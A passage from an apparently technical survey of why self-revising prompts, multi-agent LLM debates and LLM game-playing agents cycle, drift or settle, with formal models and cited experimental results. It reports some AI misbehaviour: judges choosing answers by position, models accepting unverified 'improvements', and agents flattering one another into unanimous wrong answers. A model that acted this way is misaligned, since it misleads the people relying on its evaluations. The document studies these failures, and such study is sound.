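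Twenty versions that draw on seven kinds of persona must repeat some of them, so the repetition alone means little. The order is better evidence of a cycle, because the Gardener followed the Weaver all three times. If the model had chosen evenly among the other six personas, the same one would have followed the Weaver every time in only about 3% of runs. However, this pattern comes from a single run and was picked out afterwards.

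The model justified each change by criticising the persona it was replacing. It dropped the Weaver, saying that a tapestry is dead and cannot grow, and then dropped the Gardener, saying that tending a garden is a burden. Under improvement, the same model also renamed itself repeatedly, from "Strategic Thought Partner" at version 5 to "Insight Engine" at version 20, but Stroganov describes these names as progressing without returning to earlier ones, which makes this drift rather than a cycle.

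### Were the changes improvements?

Stroganov re-examined a sample of adopted changes from the improvement runs. The model answered one of its own test questions under the old prompt and again under the new one. Then, using the old prompt, it chose the better answer, with the answers unlabeled. It judged each pair in both orders, and a verdict counted only if it chose the same answer both times. Gemini 3 Pro was no longer available for this test.

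| Model | New prompt better | Old prompt better | Choice changed with the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Most of the Claude models' successes came in comparisons of their first prompt with no prompt. Only six of their comparisons involved a later change, and each of the three outcomes occurred twice. GPT-5.1's changes more often made its answers worse, apparently because longer prompts led to wordier, less concrete replies.

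GPT-4o reversed its choice all 20 times when the order of the answers was swapped, which means it was choosing by position. A judge that guessed at random would have chosen the same answer in both orders about half the time. Stroganov treats the reversals as evidence that the changes made no detectable difference, but they show only that any differences were too small to overcome GPT-4o's position bias. A better judge might have detected some.

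None of the models seems to have considered that an apparent improvement might be due to chance. Stroganov searched 631 of their notes and explanations from the improvement runs and found no case where a model questioned the reliability of its own test or repeated one to check.

### Why a fixed score rules out a return

A loop can instead use a numerical score to decide which revisions to keep. Suppose that every version has a fixed score s, which depends only on its text, and that a revision replaces the current version only if its score is strictly higher. If the loop adopts versions v₀, v₁, v₂ and so on, then

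s(v₀) < s(v₁) < s(v₂) < …

The score rises at every step in this chain, and identical texts have equal scores, so the loop can never return to a previous version. The earlier argument about a quantity that falls at every step works the same way.

When a loop adopts only revisions that score higher than the current version, the number of possible scores limits the number of changes, as it does in DRAGO, the specification-repair system. A test with 16 questions has only 17 possible scores, so the loop can adopt at most 16 revisions. This limit holds even if the score doesn't measure anything useful, and the loop may stop at a poor version that none of the proposed revisions beats.

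The rule has to be strict, because two versions with equal scores can alternate forever if a tie is enough to replace the current one. The versions also need a common scale. A judge that compares only two versions at a time might prefer B to A, C to B, and A to C. The loop would then repeat A, B, C indefinitely, with every step counted as an improvement. Gemini's personas may have returned for a similar reason, since each one only had to seem better than the last.

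### How noise brings old versions back

A prompt's score is often an estimate. If a loop draws new test questions each round, or the model samples its answers, the same prompt can score 72% in one round and 68% in the next.

Suppose two versions of the instructions, A and B, are equally good, and each round the model proposes the one not in use. If the loop rescores both versions every round and ties are rare, the proposed version scores higher about half the time, so the loop switches versions in about half of the rounds. A fair coin switches between heads and tails at the same rate, so the loop keeps returning to both versions but has no tendency to alternate.

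A stricter rule could require the new version to lead by two standard errors, where the standard error is the typical size of a chance difference between the two scores. If the errors are normally distributed, an equally good version leads by this much about 2.3% of the time, so a swap occurs about once in 44 rounds. The chance of at least one swap in 100 rounds is still about 90%.

The stricter rule also rejects real improvements. If each version answers about 70% of questions correctly and the loop tests each on 100 new questions, two standard errors is about 13 percentage points. Even a version that is truly 13 points better would pass only half the time.

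*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) measured the effect of noise in a loop where one model edited the system prompts of small Qwen 2.5 models. The loop reused the same 40 test questions, but scores varied because the models sampled their answers. Although there was no large improvement to find, a loop that kept every edit with a higher score adopted 13 to 21 edits per run on school mathematics, depending on the model. On 120 separate questions, 72% to 100% of these edits did not raise accuracy. The smallest model ended 4.9 points below where it started.

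ZayxShawn's alternative treats each decision as a series of bets on the questions that exactly one of the two versions answers correctly. A stake starts at 1, grows by 50% whenever the new version is right, and halves whenever the old one is. The loop adopts the new version if the stake reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins. If the versions are equally good, the stake stays at 1 on average, so its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20.

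With this rule, the loop adopted fewer than one edit per run. The guarantee covers each decision separately, so 100 equally good candidates could still produce up to five false improvements on average. The experiment had only three runs per model and did not record how often an earlier prompt came back, so the needless edits could have been drift, oscillation or both.

### Locking in a lucky version

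A loop can also score the current version once, when adopting it, and compare every later candidate with that stored score. *Analyzing Evolutionary Optimization in Noisy Environments* (2013) calls this single-evaluation, as opposed to re-evaluation, which scores the current version again for each comparison.

Storing the current version's score greatly reduces swapping. Suppose every candidate is equally good and scores differ only by chance. After n candidates, the stored score is the highest of n + 1 draws, counting the original version, so the next candidate beats it with probability 1/(n + 2). Over 100 candidates, the loop makes about four changes on average, compared with about 50 if it rescores the current version each time. An abandoned version can still return if it is tested again and happens to beat the stored score. Storing the score of every version prevents this, because each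 text then has a fixed score and the proof applies.

If the loop doesn't rescore its current prompt, a lucky score can keep that prompt in place. For example, a prompt with a true accuracy of 70% might score 79% on 100 questions. A new prompt with a true accuracy of 75% would then have only about a 15% chance of beating that score on a different 100 questions. If the loop rescored the old prompt on new questions, the better prompt would win about three-quarters of the time. *Already Moderate Population Sizes Provably Yield Strong Robustness to Noise* (2024) gives this as a reason for rescoring, since an algorithm with an inflated stored score may get stuck for a long time.

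But rescoring can also make the loop abandon a good version that gets an unlucky score. Antipov and Doerr (2024), in *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It*, studied an algorithm that makes random changes to a string of n zeros and ones. The score is the number of ones before the first zero, and noise sometimes flips a digit before scoring.

With stored scores, the algorithm provably still finds the best string in a number of steps proportional to n², as it would without noise, even if noise affects a fixed share of the tests. With rescoring, it is efficient only if the share of affected tests shrinks almost as fast as 1/n². An inflated stored score does limited harm here because the algorithm can soon find a string whose true score is that high, but prompts may be harder to improve.

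In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) studied selection noise in models that rewrite their own instructions. In each of 20 rounds, a Qwen model wrote up to four new versions of an instruction for classifying text or solving mathematics problems. The best new version replaced the current one if it scored higher on a fixed set of questions. The loop stored each version's result on each question, so an abandoned instruction could not return. Hu and Tang also scored the adopted instructions on 600 questions not used for selection.

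The final selection score was 13 to 20 points higher than held-out accuracy with 16 selection questions, depending on the model and task, but only 1 to 5 points higher with 256. On a banking-query task with 16 questions, the loop was settling and its selection score rose by 12.5 points, but held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points, so the instructions were no better than at the start.

GEPA, a widely used prompt optimiser, also overestimated its gains when it used 16 validation questions. Its estimated gain on a question-classification task was 38.8 points, but the real gain was 19.2. On the banking task, the estimated gain was 18.8 points and the real gain was 1.2.

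It is less clear how much harm lock-in does. In rounds 11 to 20 of runs with 256 selection questions, only 1.7% of new instructions beat the current one on those questions, while 16% beat it on the held-out questions. Most of these held-out leads were under two points and could be measurement error, so the loop may have missed few real improvements.

Drawing new selection questions every round prevents lock-in, but it made the results worse in the one setting where Hu and Tang tried it. The loop adopted 33 instructions over three runs instead of 16, and its average held-out gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3. Most rewrites after the first were harmful, so an inflated score for the current version may have kept the loop from adopting them. This is weak evidence because there were only three runs of each kind, and the runs with new questions had fewer usable candidates.

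Hu and Tang also found that stricter acceptance rules did not improve complete runs. On question classification with 16 questions, requiring a statistically significant lead reduced held-out gain by 7 to 12 points compared with keeping any version that scored higher. ZayxShawn's strict rule did better in its own tests because there was either no improvement to find or one large one. In Hu and Tang's loops, several real but smaller improvements were possible, and a strict test on 16 questions misses most of them.

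One recommendation is to measure progress on questions that the loop never uses for selection. Scoring the first and current instructions on 64 such questions removed the average bias in the reported gain. When the loop used 16 questions for selection, this also cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7.

### Letting a model judge each revision

Many tasks have no set of questions with known answers, so the acceptance rule must rely on a model's judgement. *Refine-n-Judge* (Cayir, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested such a rule on answers to users' questions. A model rewrites an answer and then compares the new version with the old one. If it picks the new version, it rewrites that one next. Otherwise the loop stops and keeps the old version. The loop runs for at most ten rounds.

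Without the judging step, later rewrites tended to be worse. The ninth rewrite beat the sixth in only 40% of comparisons, and the fifth beat the second in 33%. With the judge, the fifth beat the second in 81%. The 81% figure overstates the judge's benefit, because an answer reached a fifth rewrite only if the judge had approved every earlier one. Most answers had only one or two rewrites.

The judge was also much less reliable by the end. When Cayir and colleagues repeated its comparisons with the answers in random order, it always made the same choice between the original and the first rewrite. Agreement fell to 80% within four rewrites and to nearly 50%, about the level expected by chance, for the decision to stop.

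A judge this unreliable could keep a loop switching between two equally good answers if the loop continued after each rejection. Stopping at the first rejection limits the switching. If every further decision is a coin toss, the loop accepts one more rewrite on average before it stops, and the chance of accepting ten in a row is less than 1 in 1,000.

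## Debates between models that do not settle

A second model may catch mistakes that the first one misses. In multi-agent debate, two or more models, called agents, answer the same question independently. Each agent then reads the others' answers and reasoning and answers again. This step, called a debate round, repeats until the agents agree or reach a round limit. If they still disagree, the system takes a majority vote or has another model decide.

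Suppose one agent answers A, another answers B, and each finds the other's argument convincing. If they update simultaneously, the first switches to B while the second switches to A, so they still disagree, and the same thing can happen in the next round. If they take turns, the first switches to B, and the second then sees that they agree.

### Two agents that average their views

A simple model shows when this swap dies out. Let x and y be the probabilities that two agents give to answer A. In each round, both agents put weight w on their own view and 1−w on the other's:

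x′ = wx + (1−w)y

y′ = wy + (1−w)x

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

x′ − y′ = (2w−1)(x − y)

Each round therefore multiplies the disagreement by 2w−1. Adding the equations gives x′ + y′ = x + y, so the average of the two views never changes.

Suppose the agents start at 0.9 and 0.3. If w = 0.5, the multiplier is zero, and both agents move to 0.6 in one round. If w = 0.2, the multiplier is −0.6. The views become 0.42 and 0.78, then 0.71 and 0.49, then 0.54 and 0.66. The agents alternate in holding the higher view, but the gap shrinks by 40% each round. If w = 0, the multiplier is −1, and the agents swap 0.9 and 0.3 forever, like two players in a repeated game who each copy the other's last move.

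Most debate systems record only each agent's preferred answer. With w = 0.2, the recorded answers would be A and B, then B and A, then A and B, and then A and A. The first three pairs are the same as those from two agents that never stop swapping answers.

If the agents take turns, the first moves to x′ = wx + (1−w)y, which multiplies the gap between them by w. The second then averages its own view with x′, which multiplies the gap by w again, so a full round multiplies it by w².

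| Weight on own view (w) | Multiplier when simultaneous | Multiplier when taking turns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.04 |
| 0 | −1 | 0 |

Taking turns never makes the agents trade places, because w² can't be negative. It speeds up agreement only when w is below about 0.41. It also gives more influence to the agent that revises second. The quantity wx + y stays the same from one full round to the next, so the agents end up agreeing on (wx + y)/(1 + w). With w = 0.5, the agent that revises first contributes a third of the final view.

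The agents may also differ in how much they defer. If their weights on their own views are u and v, each simultaneous round multiplies the gap between them by u + v − 1. They trade places only if the weights add up to less than one. An agent that always copies (u = 0) and one that never moves (v = 1) agree after a single round.

### Larger groups

*Reaching a Consensus* (DeGroot, 1974) gives a condition for consensus in groups of any size whose members repeatedly average their views, all at the same time, with fixed weights. Let P be a table of these weights, in which row i lists the weight that agent i gives to each member, including itself, and adds up to one. The product of m copies of P, written Pᵐ, shows how much each starting view contributes to each agent's view after m rounds. The group reaches consensus from any starting views if, for some m, at least one column of Pᵐ contains no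 zeros, which means that at least one agent's starting view contributes to every agent's view after m rounds.

With two agents and any w strictly between 0 and 1, this holds after one round. It fails at w = 0, because only one agent holds each starting view at any time, and at w = 1, because neither agent gives the other's view any weight. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) mention DeGroot's averaging as an analogy for debates between language models. It can only be an analogy, because the weight an LLM agent gives to each view is unknown and may change with every argument.

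Averaging also doesn't describe agents that must choose one answer. In 1980 Eric Goles and Jorge Olivos studied networks in which each agent picks one of two answers, written +1 and −1. Agent i adds up the others' answers (and possibly its own), each multiplied by a weight aᵢⱼ, and picks +1 if the total is above a threshold bᵢ. If all agents update simultaneously and influence is symmetric (aᵢⱼ = aⱼᵢ), the network always ends in a fixed point or a cycle of period two.

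The proof uses a quantity that can only fall, like the earlier arguments about energy and scores, but it compares two rounds at once:

E(t) = −Σ aᵢⱼ xᵢ(t) xⱼ(t−1) + Σ bᵢ [xᵢ(t) + xᵢ(t−1)]

Because the weights are symmetric, the change from one round to the next simplifies to

E(t+1) − E(t) = −Σᵢ [xᵢ(t+1) − xᵢ(t−1)] [Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) − bᵢ]

The second bracket is the agent's total minus its threshold, and the agent chooses its next answer to match the sign of this bracket. Assuming a total never exactly equals its threshold, if that answer differs from the one the agent gave two rounds earlier, both brackets have the same sign and E falls. E has only finitely many possible values, so it can't fall forever. Once it stops, every agent is repeating its answer from two rounds before.

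Symmetry is essential, because without it the answers can cycle with period three. For example, if three agents are arranged in a circle and each copies the next one, the answers A, B, B become B, B, A, then B, A, B, and then A, B, B again. Simultaneous updating also matters, because a symmetric network always reaches a fixed point if its agents take turns and none of them counts its own answer against itself.

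LLM agents don't meet these assumptions. They sample their answers, may trust one another unequally, and can introduce new answers. The theorem still shows which patterns deference alone can produce. For example, two agents that copy each other can swap answers forever, but three agents that each adopt the group's majority answer agree after one round.

### Debate can change answers without improving them

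Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, proved that in a simplified model of debate, an agent's belief in the correct answer is a martingale, meaning that its expected value after the next round equals its current value. Some agents become more confident in the right answer and others less, but debate by itself does not raise expected correctness. Choi, Zhu and Li attribute most of the reported gains from debate to majority voting.

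In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) found similar results. They ran debates among three copies of the same small model, either Qwen3.5-9B, Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma-4-E4B. Three rounds of debate raised accuracy by only 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points over a majority vote on the initial answers.

Average accuracy can stay the same from round to round even when every debate settles, so unchanged accuracy doesn't show that agents are cycling. Suppose two of three agents are right, and in each round every agent adopts the answer of a randomly chosen member of the group, possibly itself. Each agent then has a two-thirds chance of being right in the next round, so the expected number of right answers is still two. Every debate eventually becomes unanimous and stays that way, with two-thirds of the groups settling on the right answer and the rest on the wrong one.

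Two agents that swap a right answer and a wrong one forever also have constant average accuracy, at 50%. But the swap breaks the martingale condition for each agent, because an agent that is right in one round is certain to be wrong in the next. By a standard theorem, a probability that follows a martingale must converge, so beliefs in Choi's model settle.

### How often do agents swap answers?

*HCP-MAD* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate system that detects when agents swap answers. Two agents running different models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B in the main experiments, answer independently and then debate for up to three rounds, updating their answers simultaneously. The system records a swap when each agent gives the other's answer from the previous round, and it also checks for deadlock. After two consecutive rounds of either pattern, it stops the debate and has five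 more agents vote.

This rule can stop a debate too early. In the example with w = 0.2, the agents exchange answers twice and would agree in the next round. But the system can't distinguish this pair from one that will never agree, and asking for a vote limits the harm from a wrong guess.

On 1,474 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the two models agreed immediately on 80.1% and reached agreement through debate on another 14.3%. The remaining 5.6%, or about 82 questions, went to a vote. Liu and colleagues don't report how many of these involved the models swapping answers, how many were deadlocks, and how many ran out of rounds. Since every debate with two consecutive swaps goes to a vote, this happened on at most 5.6% of all questions, or 28% of those on which the models initially disagreed. The true rate may be much lower, because the prompt favoured deadlock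 by telling agents to change their answers only if they found a specific error in their own reasoning.

The paper's examples also show how hard it is to find a sustained swap. In one, the agents answer a simple arithmetic problem with 12 and 8, then with 8 and 12. The paper labels the next round a second exchange, but the printed answers are 8 and 12 again. This is probably a misprint, since each agent says it agrees with the other. On a harder science question, the agents swap once, from B and D to D and B, but then start trying new answers, giving A and D and finally C and B.

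*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) gives tighter limits on how often models exchange verdicts. In the study, pairs of models assigned blame in 1,000 everyday disputes from a Reddit forum, choosing among five verdicts. In simultaneous debates of up to four rounds, including the independent first one, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash failed to agree on 174 disputes. GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in only six of the 1,000 debates. Because an exchange requires both models to change their verdicts, at least 168 of the 174 failures involved no exchange.

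GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet ended 94 of their 1,000 debates without agreement, and GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in 31. By the same reasoning, the two models exchanged verdicts in at most 3.1% of the disputes. The reasoning gives no useful limit for Claude and Gemini, because each changed its verdict in about a third of their debates and only 11.5% ended without agreement.

None of these studies reports how often agents swapped answers, so these upper limits are the closest substitute for a measured frequency. They suggest that deadlock is the more common cause of continued disagreement, at least when one model rarely changes its verdict. Llama 3.1 8B may be an exception. It failed to agree with the three larger models in 28–31% of debates, and it changed its verdict frequently in 21% of those failures, compared with 5–8% for other models. With five possible verdicts, some of these changes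 were probably drift.

Models also seem to give their own previous answers extra weight, which makes swapping less likely. Batra and colleagues relabelled another agent's response as the model's own, without changing the text. This multiplied the odds of the answer it supported over the competing answer by 2.1 to 3.7, depending on the model. Moving the text to a different place in the prompt had almost no effect.

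Detecting exchanges and deadlocks mainly reduces token use. When Liu and colleagues turned off early stopping within the debate, the average number of tokens per MMLU question rose from 1,977 to 2,753, while accuracy fell only from 86.3% to 86.0%. On 198 graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell from 54.0% to 51.5%, a difference of only five questions.

### Failed agreement is not always continued disagreement

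In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) studied sycophancy between agents, using Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They looked at questions on which the agents initially disagreed and at least one was right, and counted a debate as a failure unless every agent ended with the right answer. In two-agent debates on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, about 10% of all questions fell into this category.

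The paper describes these as persistent disagreements, but its definition also includes pairs that agreed on the wrong answer. The 10% is a share of all questions. When two agents debated without a judge and only one started with the right answer, 55% to 86% of the debates failed, depending on the models and the test. If every pair had settled on one of its two starting answers at random, about 50% would have failed. The higher figures could reflect deadlocks, agents swapping answers, new wrong answers or a tendency for the wrong agent to win, but the published totals don't separate these causes.

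The failure rate was lower with three agents, at 27–52%, partly because two of the three can already be right when they first disagree. With two agents and a judge, the rate was 36–46%, but the judge has to pick an answer, so no disagreement can remain.

Yao and colleagues also varied how readily the agents agreed, using eight prompts that ranged from a "troublemaker", told to put accuracy first, to a "peacemaker", told to please the other agents. Under the averaging model, two peacemakers updating simultaneously could keep swapping answers, while a peacemaker and a troublemaker should agree quickly. Consistent with this, pairs of peacemakers tended to do worst, and the best combinations often mixed the two roles. But peacemakers could also do badly by agreeing on wrong answers, and the differences were small. Accuracy for two copies of Qwen on a common-sense test ranged only from 82.0% to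 83.9%.

In *The Consistency Illusion*, Wang and Yang (2026) had three copies of Qwen 2.5 72B answer 500 medical exam questions, and a single round of debate appeared to create disagreement. Before the debate, there were only two questions (0.4%) on which no two agents agreed. After one round, there were 76 (15.2%). On a second set of medical questions, the share rose from 5.6% to 14.2%.

Swapping can't explain this increase. If at least two of three agents give the same answer, the group has at most two different answers, so at least two agents will still match however they trade them. A group can lose its majority only if an agent gives a new answer or fails to give a readable one. One round is also too short to show a return to an earlier answer.

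Unreadable answers may account for some of the increase, and the paper doesn't explain how they were counted. It reports 84.2% accuracy on the exam questions after debate, or 421 correct out of 500. If the 76 questions without a majority counted as wrong, the agents would have been right on 421 of the other 424. That is implausible for a model that scored 83.8% by independent voting, so those questions must have been scored some other way.

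The share of questions without a majority also depended on the protocol and the model, so 15.2% is not a general rate at which debate destroys agreement. When Wang and Yang's prompt required agents to name a medical fact behind each claim and to state whether they agreed with specific claims by the others, only 0.4% of questions had no majority after the debate. In a smaller test of ordinary debate with Llama 3.3 70B, the figure was 2%.

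### When agents agree on the wrong answer

Long debates more often settle than oscillate. Batra and colleagues ran some debates for twelve rounds, with all agents updating simultaneously. Of the groups that began in disagreement, 94–99% were unanimous by round twelve, depending on the model. When the same agents reconsidered their answers without seeing the others' responses, only 35–37% of groups were unanimous. At most about 6% of the debating groups could still have been swapping answers by then. A unanimous group could in principle change its answer together, but late changes were rare.

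In these experiments, reading other agents' answers also made agents less likely to keep changing their own. For Llama 3.1 8B, 70% of debating groups made no further changes after the first round, compared with 14% of groups whose members worked alone. The figures were 90% and 80% for Qwen, and 88% and 67% for Gemma.

Debate also led more groups to settle on a wrong answer. On disputed questions with a reference answer, 40–57% of debating groups had done so by round twelve, compared with 9–21% of groups whose members worked alone. Each figure comes from only about 45 groups, so the exact percentages are uncertain. In the larger three-round experiment, debate raised the share of questions with unanimous wrong answers by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points over the control.

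Groups that began with a two-to-one split and became unanimous after three rounds settled on the majority's answer 73–83% of the time. Many agents also changed their answers before working through the problem again. Batra and colleagues interrupted agents right after they had read the others' responses and forced them to answer immediately. Of the answer changes made in debate, 49–65% already appeared in these immediate answers, compared with 13–35% of those made by agents working alone.

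A unanimous vote is therefore weaker evidence after a debate than before it. If ρ is the correlation between two agents' correctness, three agents count as 3/(1 + 2ρ) independent voters. This number falls from three when the agents are independent (ρ = 0) to one when they are always right or wrong together (ρ = 1). After twelve rounds on disputed questions, three debating agents counted as 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters.

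Wang and colleagues had three different models, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 32B, answer 4,158 questions from MMLU-Pro, first independently and then in three debate rounds. The models initially disagreed on 1,963 questions. By the end of the debate, all three agreed on a wrong answer to 469 of these (23.9%). The share ranged from 12.1% in mathematics to 34.8% in law.

By the end, the agents agreed on the right answer to 3,434 questions and on a wrong answer to 586, and they failed to reach unanimous agreement on only 138. Even if all 138 were among the initially disputed questions, those disputes ended in wrong agreement more than three times as often as in no agreement. Some groups may have started without a right answer, so the 23.9% doesn't measure how often an agent abandoned a right answer during debate, but it does show that stopping as soon as the agents agree is risky.

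One alternative is to measure how confident the agents are. Wang and colleagues had every agent give a probability for each option and averaged them. They then used questions with known answers to set a cutoff that the right answer would pass about 95% of the time. If more than one option passed, the system would flag the question for a person to decide. This rule flagged 81.9% of the unanimous wrong answers, but also 31.9% of the unanimous right ones. A simple cutoff on the probability of the leading answer worked almost as well. On law questions, the rule flagged nearly everything, including 95.9% of the right answers.

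### The same models under both protocols

Sachdeva and van Nuenen had each pair of models debate the same 1,000 disputes both simultaneously and by taking turns. Between 9% and 17% of the simultaneous debates ended without agreement, and taking turns substantially increased the rate of agreement. When GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash took turns in a group of three, they agreed on virtually every dispute.

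The averaging model predicts this direction for agents that defer heavily to one another. But preventing swaps can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1 changed its verdict too rarely in simultaneous debates for swaps to have caused most of the failures. The protocols also differ in how many chances the agents have to respond to each other. Over four rounds, two agents give seven responses in total after seeing the other's verdict if they take turns, but six if they update simultaneously.

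Nearly 90% of debates between Claude and GPT-4.1 ended in the first round when Claude went first, because GPT-4.1 usually adopted Claude's verdict, but only about 40% did when GPT-4.1 went first. The two models had agreed on 66% of disputes when answering independently, so Claude agreed with GPT-4.1 less often after reading its verdict than without reading it.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen estimated these tendencies with a statistical model. For each agent that had already given a verdict in the current round, the odds that GPT-4.1 would choose the same verdict rose by a factor of 9.2. For Claude, the factor was 1.03, which is almost no effect. Once GPT-4.1 had given a verdict, however, it was the least likely of the three to change it. The averaging model uses the same w under both protocols, but GPT-4.1 deferred to others mainly before giving its own verdict.

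A designer also can't produce faster agreement by asking for it. In simultaneous debates, Sachdeva and van Nuenen tried a prompt that told models reaching consensus was as important as finding the correct verdict. All three models changed their verdicts more often, especially GPT-4.1, but they didn't agree more often. The researchers suggest that the models moved to different verdicts instead of converging. Some may also have passed each other, as agents with a low w would, but the published rates don't show how often this happened.

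When models take turns, the order in which they speak affects the outcome. In the averaging model, the first speaker has more influence because the second speaker is the first to revise. In the three-model debates, when GPT-4.1 spoke first and Claude last, more than 70% of disputes ended with the verdict that the person asking was not at fault, which GPT-4.1 also favoured when answering alone. The effect disappeared when Claude spoke second. These disputes have no agreed right answer, so the experiment can't show whether the additional agreement improved the verdicts.

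## Agents that alternate their moves in repeated games

In a debate, an agent may change its answer because it doesn't know which answer is right. In a repeated game, the prompt can remove much of that doubt by stating how many points each combination of moves is worth. Lorè and colleagues, whose switch-rate formula appeared earlier, had two copies of the same model play such games for ten rounds. In each round, the agents chose A or B at the same time, then saw each other's choices and the points they had earned.

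The models were Qwen 2.5 7B, Granite 3.3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Falcon 3 7B. They played four games in six framings, which cast the agents as, for example, rival firms, friends or nations. In half of the matches, the agents exchanged a short message before each move. One hundred pairs played each combination, for a total of 19,200 ten-round matches.

### The four games

The table shows what an agent earns for its own move against the other agent's move.

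| Game | A against A | B against A | A against B | B against B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Snowdrift | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Stag Hunt | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Harmony | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, B earns an agent more whatever the other does, but if both play B, each gets 1 point instead of the 3 each could have had. In Snowdrift, an agent does better by playing the opposite of the other's move, and in Stag Hunt by matching it. In Harmony, A earns more whatever the other agent does, and when both play it, both get the highest score available. The prompts listed the payoffs but never named the games.

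### How often agents switched

Without messages, Qwen and Granite changed their move in nearly every round, while Falcon and Gemma were much steadier.

| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma | Snowdrift | Stag Hunt | Harmony | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.2% | 99.5% | 93.3% | 99.8% | 94.4% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 95.2% | 98.5% | 80.5% | 92.7% | 91.7% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 52.3% | 42.5% | 25.1% | 27.9% | 37.0% |
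| Gemma 2 9B | 44.0% | 53.8% | 16.7% | 13.4% | 32.0% |

Each agent had nine chances to switch moves, and 91.5% of Qwen agents and 83.2% of Granite agents switched every time. Both models' average switch rates are far above one half, the limit for memoryless choice, so random play can't explain them. The overall share of each move doesn't reveal this alternation. Qwen agents in Harmony, for example, played A 50.1% of the time, which random play could also produce.

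### Moving in step

In Harmony, both agents alternated perfectly in 591 of Qwen's 600 pairs. In 434 of these (73%), they moved in step, both playing A in one round and B in the next. In the other 157, one agent played A whenever the other played B. Among Granite's perfectly alternating pairs, 59% moved in step in Harmony and 80% in Snowdrift.

Tit-for-tat, a well-known strategy in which a player copies the other's previous move, doesn't make agents alternate if both open with A, because both then stay at A. The table compares it with two other simple rules, assuming both agents follow the same one.

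| Rule | Both open with A | One opens with A, the other with B |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the other's last move | Both stay at A | They alternate out of step |
| Do the opposite of the other's last move | They alternate in step | Neither changes |
| Do the opposite of one's own last move | They alternate in step | They alternate out of step |

Only an agent that avoids repeating its own moves produces both of the patterns seen in the experiment. If both agents follow that rule, their opening moves determine whether they alternate in step. Two copies of one model with almost identical prompts will often open with the same letter, which would explain why most pairs were in step. Lorè and colleagues say that a tendency not to repeat the latest move would fit their data, but they didn't test it. A test would require changing how the prompt presents earlier rounds.

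In Snowdrift, the best reply to the other agent's last move is the opposite move, so alternation there could be strategic. However, this would not explain the 12% of Qwen's perfectly alternating Snowdrift pairs that were out of step. In Harmony, the best reply is always A, so an agent that played it would never alternate.

### What alternation cost in Harmony

Two agents that always play A in Harmony earn 5 points each per round. If they alternate in step, they earn 5 and 0 in turn, an average of 2.5. Out of step, they earn 3 and 1, an average of 2. Given the share of Qwen pairs that moved in step, the expected average is

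0.734 × 2.5 + 0.266 × 2 ≈ 2.37

This matches the average Lorè and colleagues measured. Over ten rounds, a typical Qwen agent gave up about 26 of a possible 50 points. An agent that kept playing A would have averaged 4 points per round even if its partner had continued alternating.

The agents' instructions do not explain the loss. In all six framings, agents were told to maximise their own total points and that points were the only measure of their performance. They didn't know how many rounds they would play. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this makes the best strategy debatable, because the value of playing A depends on how the other agent will respond later. It makes no difference in Harmony, because A is better against either move and no outcome gives more than 5 points.

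The prompts included a warning that the other agent might pursue points at the player's expense, which hardly fits Harmony. They also included instructions to reason step by step but reply with a single letter. Either feature might have confused a small model, but they don't change which move earns more.

Alternation can be sensible in other games. If two agents take turns playing B in Snowdrift, each earns 5 and 1 alternately, an average of 3, the same as if both always played A. People often take turns in Battle of the Sexes, where two players want to attend the same event but prefer different ones. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) found that GPT-4 seemed able to predict a partner's alternating choices but did not match them.

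### Best-response cycles

In some games, players have a reason to keep changing their moves. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. One wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ, so the loser would always have done better by showing the other side. If the players take turns and each chooses the best reply to the other's last move, the loser switches and becomes the winner, and then the other player switches. This pattern, called a best-response cycle, goes through all four combinations before starting again.

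A fixed point of this process is a pure Nash equilibrium, as *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games* (2017) explains. In such an equilibrium, each player has a definite move and neither can gain by changing alone. Matching pennies has no pure equilibrium, so the cycle never ends. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) found that players fail to converge when their best responses form a cycle and they learn fast enough. Such cycles are also common in larger games with randomly drawn payoffs, according to *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* (2026).

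When both players update at the same time, the cycle takes four rounds. With the move of the player who wants a match listed first, the rounds run HH, HT, TT, TH and then HH again. Each player shows one side twice and then the other side twice, so each switches in half of the rounds. Even where the payoffs drive a cycle, then, players who reply to each other's last move would not alternate every round.

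Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, had larger models play 50 rounds of matching pennies against copies of themselves. At temperature 0, both copies of Llama 3 70B, Qwen 2.5 32B and Qwen 2.5 72B settled into alternating between heads and tails in step, so their coins kept matching. With two of the three models, the same player won all 50 rounds. The losing player's prompt correctly specified that it needed to differ to win. If it had repeated a move once and then resumed alternating, it would have won every later round for as long as its opponent kept alternating.

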